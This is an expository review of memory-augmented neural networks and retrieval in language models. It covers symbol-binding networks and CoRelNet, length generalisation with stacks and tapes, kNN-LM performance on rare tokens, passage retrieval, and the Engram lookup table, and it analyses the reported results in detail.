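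In these experiments the rule stays the same, but the objects it applies to are new. For example, a person who has learned to recognise the pattern ABA in "ga ni ga" also recognises it in "wo fe wo". In *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) tested whether a neural network could do the same with images. They used 100 characters, withheld some from training, and tested the network on problems made up entirely of the withheld ones.

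There were four tasks:

- decide whether two images are the same or different;
- given a pair of images that are either the same or different, choose which of two other pairs has the same relation;
- given a row of three images and a second row with one missing, find the image that completes the same set of three;
- given a row with a pattern such as ABA or ABB, complete a second row of different images in the same pattern.

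The Emergent Symbol Binding Network keeps an image's appearance separate from its role in the problem. Its memory has two columns. An encoder turns each image into a vector z, which goes into one column, and a recurrent controller writes a vector k into the other. When a new image arrives, the system compares its z with the stored image vectors and passes the corresponding k vectors to the controller, which never receives an image vector.

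Since the search runs on the image vectors, they act as keys in the usual sense and the k vectors act as values, although Webb and colleagues label the columns the other way round. The read at each step is

w(i) = exp(z · z_i) / Σ_j exp(z · z_j)

c(i) = σ(γ (z · z_i) + β)

r = g Σ_i w(i) (k_i, c(i))

Here σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, g is a gate that the controller sets, and γ and β are learned numbers. The controller receives r, which combines the retrieved k vectors with a confidence c that depends on how good the match was.

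Suppose the pattern is ABA. The third image matches the first entry, so the controller receives the note it wrote at step one, with high confidence. It would receive nearly the same thing for any other pair of images in that pattern, so it can learn the rule from a few characters and apply it to all the others.

The confidence value solves a problem with normalised weights. In the same-or-different task, the memory holds only one entry when the second image arrives, so its weight w(1) is 1 whether or not the images match. At the start of training, when γ = 1 and β = 0, a similarity of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 and a similarity of −2 gives 0.12. When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence value, accuracy fell on the two tasks that ask whether images are the same, but not on the other two, where finding the best match is enough.

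The table shows test accuracy with the most characters withheld. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, lets each item in a sequence use information from all the others.

| Task | Withheld | Symbol-binding network | Neural Turing Machine | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 98 of 100 | 100.0% | 53.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Matching relations | 95 of 100 | 95.0% | 80.1% | 79.8% | 50% |
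| Completing a set | 95 of 100 | 99.7% | 34.0% | 32.1% | 25% |
| Completing a pattern | 95 of 100 | 99.2% | 64.9% | 67.1% | 25% |

The training sets in these conditions were tiny. The same-or-different task had four training problems when 98 characters were withheld. The symbol-binding network also learned faster, reaching nearly perfect training accuracy within 100 to 200 updates, while the other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands.

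The competing models handled new characters well when training included enough different ones. On the set-completion task with 50 characters withheld, the Neural Turing Machine scored 95.2%, an LSTM without external memory 94.8% and the Transformer 95.0%. They failed when training included only five characters, too few to show that a character's identity is irrelevant. With 95 characters withheld, the LSTM scored 34.8%, so the Neural Turing Machine's memory made no real difference on that task in either condition, and having an external memory wasn't enough to produce the generalisation.

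Part of the result also comes from temporal context normalisation, a preprocessing step that rescales the image vectors in each problem relative to one another. Every network in the table above uses it. Without it, the symbol-binding network fell from 99.7% to 62.0% on set completion and from 95.0% to 51.0% on matching relations, and it failed to learn the same-or-different task. It still scored 95.2% on pattern completion.

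### The same result without the memory

Kerg and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, asked which parts of this design were necessary. Their network, CoRelNet, has no external memory or recurrent controller. It encodes all the images, computes the similarity between every pair, normalises each row of the resulting table with a softmax, and feeds the table to a small feedforward network that gives the answer. For the pattern ABA, the table has a high value in the cell for the first and third images, whatever the images are.

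On the four tasks above, CoRelNet did at least as well as the symbol-binding network. Kerg and colleagues then compared the two on visual games in which the network judges whether shapes on a grid obey a rule. The table gives accuracy on shapes that did not appear in training.

| Rule | CoRelNet | Symbol-binding network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes are the same | 94.7% | 60.9% | 96.3% |
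| Two outer shapes in a line match | 96.6% | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Two rows follow the same pattern | 97.7% | 81.1% | 50.3% |
| Colour and shape match separately (four answers) | 47.2% | 31.2% | 89.1% |

In further tests, accuracy on new images fell when the researchers gave the final stage the image vectors as well as the similarities, because the network then fitted details of the training images. It also fell when they replaced the plain dot product with a learned version that treats its two inputs differently. The learned version could in principle have reproduced the plain one, but it didn't learn to. An image encoder with random, untrained weights worked about as well as a trained one, because the encoder only had to give different images different vectors.

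The review *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) attributes the success of both networks to this restriction, that the part of the network making the decision receives only relations between objects. The older Relation Net architecture also compares objects in pairs, but it uses a general-purpose network that can pass on details of their appearance. The review describes the Relation Net as prone to shortcuts that fit the training data but fail on new objects.

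The restriction makes some tasks harder. CoRelNet did much worse than the Transformer when it had to judge colour and shape separately, probably because one similarity score per pair cannot show whether the colour or the shape matched. When Kerg and colleagues added irrelevant background colours, models with random encoders did poorly, and even those with trained encoders often needed strong regularisation to ignore the colour.

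CoRelNet could also generalise to some relations it hadn't seen in training. In one test it trained on rows of four with at most two distinct objects and was nearly perfect on rows with three distinct objects. Its accuracy dropped when training also left out the patterns ABAA and ABAB, but not when it left out only one of them. Like the linear model that Zhou and colleagues analysed, CoRelNet could handle a new combination as long as training had covered the parts.

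The symbol-binding network therefore generalised because of the restriction, and a memory is only one way to impose that restriction. A memory still has one advantage, which is that it can grow with the input. CoRelNet's final stage has a separate weight for every pair of positions, so it works only for a fixed number of objects.

### Inputs longer than any in training

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using sequences of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500 symbols. They classified the tasks by the kind of memory a simple machine would need to solve them.

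Regular tasks need only a fixed number of states. Checking whether a string has an even number of ones, for example, takes one bit of memory however long the string is. Context-free tasks need a stack, where only the top item is accessible. To reverse a string, the machine puts each symbol on the stack and then takes them off again. Context-sensitive tasks need a tape on which the machine can move back and forth. Repeating a string in its original order is one such task, because a stack would return it backwards.

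The researchers compared a plain recurrent network (RNN), the same network with either a stack or a tape added, LSTMs and Transformers. They made the stack and tape large enough for the longest test. Each score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the unseen lengths, for the best of ten or more training runs. They counted a score of 90% or more as success.

| Task | Type | RNN | RNN + stack | RNN + tape | LSTM | Transformer |
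|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of ones | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Solve an equation | Context-free | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 25.7 |
| Repeat a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
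| Multiply binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Sort symbols | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Of the 15 tasks, the network with a tape succeeded on 11, the one with a stack on 7, the LSTM on 5, the plain RNN on 4 and the Transformer on 2. Only the networks with a stack or tape succeeded on any context-free or context-sensitive task except sorting, which a network can do by counting how often each symbol occurs, without remembering the order. The LSTM can count, and the Transformer does best when order doesn't matter.

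More training data didn't remove the failures, even though the networks could fit the training sequences perfectly. Delétang and colleagues examined some of the successful networks and found that, on arithmetic with brackets, the stack network stored its running result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed. A programmer would use the same method, which works for sequences of any length.

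The researchers suspect that the Transformers did poorly on longer sequences because of how they represent position. Positions beyond 40 produce values that did not occur in training, and the network's activations for sequences of length 150 looked quite different from those for length 40. In the main experiments, the networks had to answer without reading back their own output. A current language model can write out intermediate steps or run a program, which gives it something like a tape, so these scores don't show that such a system would fail.

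The best of several runs shows that a network can learn a task, but not that it usually will. Even a successful network may fail on inputs longer than 500 symbols, because small numerical errors in each memory update add up.

### When the controller is the weak point

The differentiable neural computer has a more flexible memory than a tape, with search by content and links that record the order of writes, but it can still generalise poorly to longer inputs. Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, trained it on sequences of 5 to 15 items and found that, with its usual LSTM controller, it could reliably copy sequences of only up to 17 items.

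They suspected the controller, an LSTM whose internal state changes at every step. On a long input, the state can drift into regions that never occurred in training, where the controller's instructions to the memory become unpredictable. Plots of the state during sorting fitted this explanation. With the ordinary controller, the state kept moving and never returned to earlier values, whereas an algorithm that handles items one by one should repeat the same few states in a loop.

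They squashed the controller's internal state into the range −1 to 1 at every step and added a penalty to the training loss that pulls nearby states closer together, which encourages the network to revisit them. They also removed a second route by which an LSTM passes information between steps, because the controller could have used it to bypass these constraints.

The table gives the longest input on which the median of ten training runs scored above 95%. The original memory had 50 rows. Ofner and Kern replaced it with one of 500 rows without retraining.

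| Task | Ordinary, 50 rows | Constrained, 50 rows | Ordinary, 500 rows | Constrained, 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 17 | 39 | 10 | 150 |
| Sort | 23 | 48 | 10 | 15 |
| Differences between neighbours | 24 | 37 | 20 | 250 |
| Add two binary sequences | 40 | 41 | 60 | 400 |
| Evaluate a logical expression | 32 | 29 | 25 | 20 |
| Shift by half the length | 16 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Search for a number | 18 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

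With the original memory, the constraints roughly doubled the length that the network could copy or sort. For sorting, the new length was close to the memory's limit of 50 rows. With the larger memory, the constrained network could copy sequences ten times longer than any it had trained on. The ordinary network did worse than before, which suggests that its method depended on the memory's size. The sorting figure of 15 understates performance, because accuracy stayed at about 90%, just below the threshold, almost up to the new limit of 500.

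Constraining the controller did not help with the shifting, searching or logic tasks. In the search task, some constrained controllers developed loops but still failed on longer inputs, so loops often accompany generalisation but don't guarantee it.

A controller with no internal state, which has to keep everything in the external memory, also beat the ordinary controller at copying (41 items) and sorting (39). It failed on logical expressions at every length, and on every task when the memory grew. A large memory therefore doesn't help unless the controller has learned to use it in a way that doesn't depend on the length of the training examples.

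The number of steps can also be a limit. Delétang and colleagues point out that the number of operations in long multiplication grows with the square of the input's length. A network that performs one step per symbol cannot finish it, however much it can store. *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (2024) argues that the differentiable neural computer needs a longer planning phase, in which it receives blank inputs for several steps and can work on its memory before it answers.

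In *MEMO*, Koster, Zambaldi and colleagues found a similar limit in tasks that require linking several stored facts, such as inferring that A is connected to C from separate records of A with B and B with C. Existing memory networks struggled when the chain was long. The team's own network stores the items in each fact separately and chooses how many times to read the memory before answering. It solved the tasks and also found shortest paths between points.

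### Storing the problem and storing past experience

Santoro's network, the symbol-binding network, the stack and tape networks and the differentiable neural computer all used working memory. Their results show that a network can use a structured store to apply a learned procedure to new material, but they don't show that a record of earlier problems helps.

A record of solved examples would be almost useless for the tasks with longer inputs. There are about two trillion binary strings of length 41, so the record would practically never contain the string in question, and the reversal of the most similar stored string would usually be wrong. The procedure for solving the task does carry over to longer inputs, and in these networks it is in the weights.

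Kaiser's synthetic task is the opposite case. Its random table has no procedure to learn beyond finding the digits, so success depends entirely on the stored pairs. Long-tailed image recognition falls between the two, because a photograph of a rare species is similar but not identical to other photographs of that species.

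## Language models that look up stored text: results by rarity

A small set of words makes up most written text, while most names and technical terms appear only a few times. In 2019, Khandelwal and colleagues proposed that kNN-LM, their language model with a searchable datastore of next words, would be especially useful for these rare words. They reasoned that recognising similar passages is easier than predicting the next word. For example, an English speaker who cannot name any of Dickens's books still knows that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" lead to the same words. A model that matches a new passage to a stored one can take the next word from the store instead of from its weights.

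### What the first experiments measured

Khandelwal and colleagues tested models with 247 million parameters and measured perplexity, for which lower is better.

| Text to predict | Text the model trained on | Text in the datastore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | None | 18.65 |
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | 16.12 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | None | 19.59 |
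| Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | None | 15.17 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | 13.73 |
| Books | Wikipedia | None | 34.84 |
| Books | Wikipedia | Books | 20.47 |
| Books | Books | None | 11.89 |

On WikiText-103, a standard benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the datastore lowered perplexity even though it held only text on which the model had already trained. On a larger Wikipedia collection, searching 3 billion tokens worked better than training on them. On books, the datastore closed about 63% of the perplexity gap between a model trained only on Wikipedia and one trained on books.

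The systems compared on the larger collection had very unequal resources. The 3-billion-token datastore takes up more than 180 GB at 64 bytes per key, while either model's weights take up about 1 GB. A larger model trained on all 3 billion tokens might have done as well as the system with the datastore.

These scores are averages over every token, so they can't show whether rare patterns gained more than common ones. For that, Khandelwal and colleagues relied on examining by hand cases where the datastore gave the correct word a much higher probability than the model did. These typically involved names, facts or sentences that nearly duplicated the training text.

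Choosing cases this way shows that the big successes are often rare patterns, but not that the datastore usually helps with rare patterns. Suppose it greatly improves predictions on 100 of 1,000 rare patterns, worsens them on the other 900, and greatly improves them on 50 common patterns. Two-thirds of the big successes would then be rare patterns, even though the datastore worsened predictions on 90% of the rare patterns.

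Two further experiments give better support for keeping examples outside the weights. In one, Khandelwal and colleagues trained the model without dropout, which regularises a network by randomly switching off parts of it. The model memorised its whole training set, but its perplexity on new text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the ordinary model. Mixing the two models' predictions improved perplexity by only 0.1, whereas the datastore improved it by 1.9. In the other, they mixed in an n-gram model, which predicts from exact matches of the last few words. This improved perplexity by only about 0.2, so the datastore's advantage depended on its learned keys as well as the words it stored.

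### Rare contexts and rare targets

A pattern can be rare because its context (the text so far) is rare or because its target (the next token) is rare. The five examples that Khandelwal and colleagues published mostly have unusual contexts and ordinary targets. For instance, a passage about Anzac Day continues with "honour", and a description of a mushroom species continues with "develops". In the Anzac example, the datastore contained a passage with almost the same wording. Retrieval gave "honour" a probability of 0.995, compared with 0.025 from the model alone, so a mixture with a weight of λ = 0.25 on retrieval gives about 0.27.

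The difference matters because each neighbour adds probability to its stored target. Stored passages on many subjects can supply neighbours whose target is "honour", but a target that occurs five times in the datastore can have at most five of the 1,024 neighbours. If all the neighbours are equally far from the query, those five give the target a probability of 0.5%. To reach 50%, the five keys must be closer to the query than the others by about 5.3 units of squared distance, or about 53 with a temperature of 10, which flattens the weights.

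Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that the rarity of a context is almost unrelated to the rarity of its target. The correlation between how often the last one to five tokens of a context occurred and how often the target occurred ranged from −0.12 to −0.01. Good results on rare contexts are therefore no evidence of good results on rare targets.

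### Gains from repeated text

Near-duplicate passages like the one in the Anzac example account for much of the average gain on WikiText-103, the benchmark behind the original examples. The gain fell by about three-quarters when Drozdov and colleagues deleted such passages from the datastore. But a datastore can help without near-duplicates. On PG-19, a collection of books with much less repetition, the full datastore lowered perplexity from 50.95 to 43.93, and the filtered one still lowered it to 44.97.

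Drozdov and colleagues also split the WikiText-103 scores by part of speech and found that the datastore helped most with those the model predicted worst. For adjectives, it reduced perplexity by 16.3% from 105.37. However, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) found in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* that a datastore raised the probability of the correct token for 42% of tokens overall and for fewer than 40% of adjectives. The two teams used different base models, but their results are compatible because a few very large gains can outweigh many small losses in the average.

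### A test set rich in rare tokens

Nishida and colleagues tested rare targets directly. They used GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers had left Wikipedia out of its training data, and built the datastore from WikiText-103. The memory therefore held a kind of text new to the model, as when an agent's memory is refilled for a new domain. Because the benchmark's usual test articles share a lot of wording with its training articles, the researchers made a new split, testing on the documents with the highest share of one-to-four-token sequences that occur only once in the collection.

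The datastore lowered perplexity by 25% on the usual split, from 14.37 to 10.74, and by 9% on the new one, from 17.30 to 15.68. Nishida and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the rare tokens. But the new split also has less text in common with the datastore, and Drozdov's deletion experiment shows that this alone can shrink the gain.

Mixing in the datastore raises a token's probability only if the datastore alone gives that token a higher probability than GPT2-XL does. On average, the datastore gave the correct token a lower probability than GPT2-XL did when that token occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, and a much lower one when it occurred fewer than 1,000 times. Fewer than 1,200 different tokens can occur 100,000 or more times in a datastore of 117 million tokens, so nearly all of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 falls below that threshold.

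| Target token | Occurrences in the datastore | Average probability from the datastore | Average probability from GPT2-XL | Searches that found the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

GPT2-XL may score highly on such rare words partly because it can copy them from earlier in the same text. For example, the sample context for "FreeBSD", an operating system, begins with that name. The datastore's entries come from other articles, which rarely mention FreeBSD.

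Of the three reasons Nishida and colleagues found for the datastore's poor results, the most important is that the search often misses rare tokens. With 1,024 neighbours, it almost always finds at least one entry for a token that occurs 100,000 times or more. For tokens that occur fewer than ten times, it does so less than half the time, and when it finds none, the datastore gives the correct token zero probability. Retrieving more neighbours finds more of the rare tokens, but it also brings in more entries for other words. Changing the number of neighbours or the temperature did not remove the deficit.

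Another reason is that the keys of a rare token are scattered among those of other tokens. The researchers measured how far each token's keys lay from their average position, and these distances varied more, relative to their mean, for rare tokens. This is indirect evidence of scattering, because it measures how uneven the distances are, not how large. They also found that for tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, the key closest to each entry usually belonged to a different token. This is partly unavoidable, because a token that occurs once has no other key.

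Compression distorts the keys of rare tokens more than those of common ones, and the datastore did worse where the distortion was larger. The correlation between a token's compression error and its gain from the datastore was only −0.20, so compression probably explains a small part of the deficit on rare tokens. Xu and colleagues found that longer words, which tend to be less common, did slightly better with an approximate choice of neighbours than with an exact one. However, they left out words that occurred fewer than ten times in their evaluation text, and their model had trained on the same text that filled its datastore.

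The researchers also sorted the test tokens by how rare their contexts were. The datastore's probabilities and the model's followed similar trends whether they measured rarity by the last token or the last five, so rare contexts got no special benefit either.

### Lower probability but better perplexity

Despite the losses on rare tokens, the datastore may not have raised their perplexity. Nishida and colleagues compared ordinary averages of probabilities, but perplexity depends on the average of their logarithms, which a single very low probability can dominate. The invented figures below show the difference for a rare token that appears ten times in a test set, with λ = 0.25.

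| | Model alone | Datastore alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in eight places | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Probability in the other two | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.226 |
| Average probability | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Perplexity | 6.9 | Infinite | 3.0 |

The datastore's average probability for the correct token is less than half the model's, so mixing it in lowers the average. Perplexity still falls by more than half, because the mixture avoids the two very bad predictions. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of average can differ, but expect similar trends. Measuring perplexity separately by token frequency would show whether the datastore also lowers it for real rare tokens.

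The relevant average depends on how the model is used. Avoiding very bad predictions is valuable when judging how plausible an existing text is or compressing it. When the model writes text by sampling one token at a time, the ordinary average measures how often it would produce the right token, which falls from 40% to about 35% in the example.

Wang, Song and colleagues found that adding a datastore to a language model did not improve the text it wrote. They gave GPT-2 small the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150, with and without the datastore. The datastore had lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. But when three professional editors and teachers each compared 45 pairs of continuations, they preferred the text written without it 51% of the time. If the datastore helped with rare facts, the model should have reproduced more of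 the names in the real continuation, but its score for overlap with those names was 0.13 with the datastore and 0.14 without it.

The searches also became less reliable as the text grew longer. The datastore's predictions spread over more words, and did so faster than the model's own predictions. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that the model's writing drifts away from anything in the datastore, so the queries are increasingly out of distribution.

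### Why a store of familiar text helps

A datastore of the model's own training text improves predictions, which is puzzling if datastores often fail on rare targets. Xu and colleagues traced much of the gain to the use of two layers of the model rather than to retrieval. A language model normally predicts the next word from its final internal vector, but the datastore's keys come from a slightly earlier layer, so kNN-LM combines predictions from two different representations of the same context.

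To measure this effect, they replaced the datastore with a second output layer, trained on the earlier view, with one vector per word in the vocabulary. Mixing its predictions with the model's lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with 19.10 for the full datastore. By their calculation, this recovers about 55% of the datastore's gain. The second layer doesn't store individual passages, so that part of the gain can't depend on retrieving a rare passage.

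The rest of the gain does seem to need a large store. Xu and colleagues gave each word up to nine vectors and found no consistent improvement, even when the number depended on the word's frequency. Perplexity fell almost linearly as they let the system search a larger share of the datastore.

They also rejected simple memorisation as an explanation, because mixing in a second model that had overfitted the training set didn't help. Khandelwal and colleagues had found nearly the same result but drawn the opposite conclusion, that a model should memorise in a datastore and not in its weights. The experiment doesn't show which conclusion is right, because a network that overfits also becomes worse at recognising similar contexts. Access to stored examples might still help a network that recognises such contexts well.

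*MLP Memory* (2025) replaces the datastore with a compact network trained to produce the predictions that a search would have returned. The datastore for WikiText-103 takes up nearly 500 GB, even with GPT-2 small. But the network has to learn rare entries by gradient descent, a difficulty that a datastore avoids.

Xu and colleagues found that the gain shrinks as the base model improves. In the GPT-2 family, the datastore lowered perplexity from 18.25 to 14.84 for a model with 82 million parameters, but only from 10.56 to 9.76 for one with 774 million. The larger GPT2-XL gained 25% on the usual split in Nishida's study, but it had never trained on Wikipedia. The GPT-2 models in Xu's comparison probably had, since the small one's scores match those of the version Wang, Song and colleagues used, which had been fine-tuned on WikiText-103. The benefit of a datastore therefore depends on what the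 model has already learned as well as on its size.

Much of the possible gain is also lost because the system mixes the language model's and the datastore's predictions in fixed proportions. If Xu's main model could always pick whichever prediction gave the correct token the higher probability, it would reach a perplexity of 14.23 instead of 19.17. No real system can do this, since it would need to know the correct token in advance, but the difference indicates how much a better rule for weighting the datastore's predictions could add.

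### Stores that don't match the text or the task

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built one datastore of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. The table gives perplexity on new text of both kinds.

| Model | Wikipedia, no store | General store | Maths store | Maths, no store | General store | Maths store |
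|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 | 7.90 | 8.75 | 7.23 |
| Llama 3 | 9.70 | 9.32 | 10.37 | 5.36 | 6.03 | 5.22 |
| Mistral | 9.72 | 9.29 | 10.49 | 5.64 | 6.41 | 5.59 |

The matching datastore always lowered perplexity, though by no more than 5% for the two stronger models. The mismatched datastore always raised it, as expected from a normalised read-out, and for those two models the increase was larger than the reduction from the matching datastore.

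Lower perplexity did not make the models better at answering questions. On two sets of questions that draw on Wikipedia, the general datastore changed Llama 3's score little, from 23.64% to 24.00% on Natural Questions and from 25.14% to 24.48% on HotpotQA. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Llama 2's score fell from 14.83% to 13.48% with the maths datastore and to 12.05% with the general one. When Geng and colleagues tuned λ on a few labelled examples from HotpotQA and from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the best value was close to zero.

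Results were better on simpler tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but the gains were mostly small and uneven. The general datastore raised Llama 3's accuracy by 7 points on one test of whether one sentence follows from another, but the scores move in steps of 1/56, which implies a test of 56 questions and a gain of four. The same datastore lowered its accuracy on a similar test from 70.76% to 61.37%. The maths datastore made Llama 2 better at classifying film reviews, but in an example the researchers examined, the retrieved passages were unrelated to the review and the answer was correct by coincidence.

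To test whether retrieval errors explained the poor results, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the test questions and answers, so that the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. Llama 3 then scored 95.60% on the multiple-choice OpenBookQA, but only 46.40% on Natural Questions and 49.85% on HotpotQA. Perplexity on HotpotQA fell from 158.26 to 8.15, so the datastore made the correct answers far more probable, but often not the most probable.

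Geng and colleagues treat this as a limit on reasoning, but it may come partly from λ, the weight given to the datastore. They considered values up to 0.3 in their main experiments. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.1. Even if every neighbour has the right token, its final probability is 0.37 and the wrong token's is 0.42, so the datastore can't correct the mistake.

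Their examples also show failures that a larger λ would make worse. When asked for an actor who appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, the system retrieved names from the first series only, because the two facts were in different passages. When asked for a heavy bomber introduced in 1938, it answered B-25 instead of B-17. Geng and colleagues found that the neighbours tend to favour names that are common in the datastore, so the system can choose a common wrong name over a rare correct one.

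### Rare words in tests of grammar

Liu and Kim (2026) report the most favourable evidence by rarity in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*. They tested GPT-2 XL and a small GPT-2 trained on 50 million words chosen to resemble the language that children hear. They measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical sentence paired with it. A pair counted as rare if its content words occurred fewer than 1,000 times on average in the training text, and as common if they occurred more than 10,000 times.

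| Construction | Words | GPT-2 XL alone | With datastore | Small model alone | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Common | 96% | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Rare | 71% | 83% | 60% | 76% |
| Wh-questions | Common | 93% | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| Wh-questions | Rare | 69% | 74% | 61% | 70% |
| Relative clauses | Common | 89% | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | Rare | 41% | 70% | 48% | 65% |

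The datastore improved results on rare words in all six comparisons but made little difference for most common words. A gap between rare and common words remained in all six. The largest gain was on relative clauses, where GPT-2 XL without the datastore did worse than guessing.

These results are compatible with Nishida's because the two studies test different uses of the datastore. In a test of subject–verb agreement, the rare noun is in the context, and the model has to choose between two forms of a verb. A stored sentence with different nouns but the same structure can make the correct form more probable. The model also has to rank only two sentences, so the datastore can help by shifting their relative probabilities without making a rare word likely.

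Liu and Kim's further tests support this account. When they searched with vectors that represent word meanings but not sentence structure, accuracy was mostly no better than without a datastore. Accuracy on rare items rose when the retrieved set included sentences with the same structure. Sentences chosen at random from a set with matching structures worked at least as well as the most similar sentences from a set without them. Liu and Kim caution that the tests don't cleanly separate structure from meaning.

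Retrieving 16 neighbours worked better than retrieving 1 or 1,024 in all six rare conditions, which suggests that settings chosen for average perplexity may work poorly on rare cases. But Liu and Kim chose their main settings because they worked well on rare items, so the gains in the table are probably somewhat optimistic. Both this study and the one by Nishida and colleagues used GPT-2 models, a design from 2019, so neither shows how retrieval would change a current model's predictions on rare words.

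### Looking up whole passages

Some systems search for a passage and put it in the model's prompt, instead of using nearest neighbours to predict each token. A single stored mention of a rare name can then be enough, since the model can copy it from the prompt. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about little-known people and things. Retrieval greatly improved the models' answers, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters that used it performed about as well as the much larger GPT-3 without it.

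*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) counts how often Wikipedia mentions an entity and how often it mentions a given fact about that entity. Retrieval was more reliable than the model's own recall for rarely mentioned facts. The model did better without retrieval on well-known facts, even when the entity was obscure, and a wrong passage could lead it to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Using retrieval only where the counts favoured it raised accuracy by up to 10.1%.

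A similar approach helps models write rare words. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) gives a model earlier examples of code with a reviewer's comments on it. Every model tested produced more of the correct rare tokens (those occurring at most 20 to 100 times in training, depending on the cutoff) with retrieval than without it. The measure counts only correct tokens, so a system would not lose points for also inserting more wrong rare words.

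These successes are evidence that retrieval helps when the stored text covers a rare subject. Most of the little-known subjects in such tests have an article, which the system can find by name. kNN-LM instead has to find the right word using an internal vector for the text so far, in a store where that word may have five entries among a hundred million.

Passage search can also favour documents about common subjects, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering long-tail questions, adds that language models tend to confuse rare facts with popular ones. A question about an obscure person may therefore bring back a passage about a better-known one, and a model that knows little about either is unlikely to notice the mistake.

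## Lookup tables trained inside language models

A datastore search can miss a rare name because the name has only a few entries among millions. A system that computes an entry's address directly from the words doesn't have to search. Engram, which researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2026, works this way. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) attach a large table of vectors to a language model. At each token, the last two or three tokens of the text determine which few rows the model reads.

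Gradient descent trains the table's rows along with the rest of the model, so the rows for "Princess of Wales" come to hold whatever helped the model predict text around that phrase, rather than the stored examples of a kNN-LM datastore. The table is a borderline case of external memory. Its rows are stored separately from the ordinary weights, but they are still parameters, and nobody can add a fact to them in one write or delete what came from one document.

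The table shares one advantage with a store of examples. Training on one phrase doesn't alter rows that only other phrases use. This makes a high learning rate less risky, and Cheng and colleagues trained the rows at five times the usual rate. Rare phrases still get few updates, because a row changes only when a phrase that uses it appears.

### How a lookup works

The system first merges equivalent tokens. Tokenisers often give different numbers to "Apple" and "apple", so a fixed function P maps tokens with the same normalised text to one number. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. At position t, the system then forms the short sequences that end there:

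g(t, n) = (P(x_{t−n+1}), …, P(x_t)), for n = 2, …, N

With N = 3, when the text reaches the last word of "Princess of Wales", the sequences are "of wales" and "princess of wales".

There are too many possible sequences to give each its own row, since 100,000 tokens make 10 billion pairs. The system uses a hash function instead, a fixed formula that turns a sequence into a row number. Two sequences can land on the same row, which is called a collision. To limit the damage, Engram uses K hash functions φ for each length n, each with its own table E:

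z(t, n, k) = φ_{n,k}(g(t, n))

It joins the retrieved rows end to end into one vector:

e_t = (E_{2,1}[z(t, 2, 1)], …, E_{N,K}[z(t, N, K)])

With N = 3 and K = 8, this vector combines 16 rows. Two word pairs that collide in one table will almost certainly use different rows in the other seven, so their joined vectors still differ.

The vector e_t is the same whatever the rest of the text is about, so the model needs a way to ignore it. Two learned matrices turn e_t into a key and a value, and a gate α compares the key with the model's current internal vector h_t, which has d numbers:

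k_t = W_K e_t, v_t = W_V e_t

α_t = σ(RMSNorm(h_t) · RMSNorm(k_t) / √d)

Here σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its entries have a typical size of 1. Ignoring any learned scaling, the gate equals σ(√d cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. With d = 2,560, the gate is 0.93 when the cosine is 0.05, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.07 when it is −0.05.

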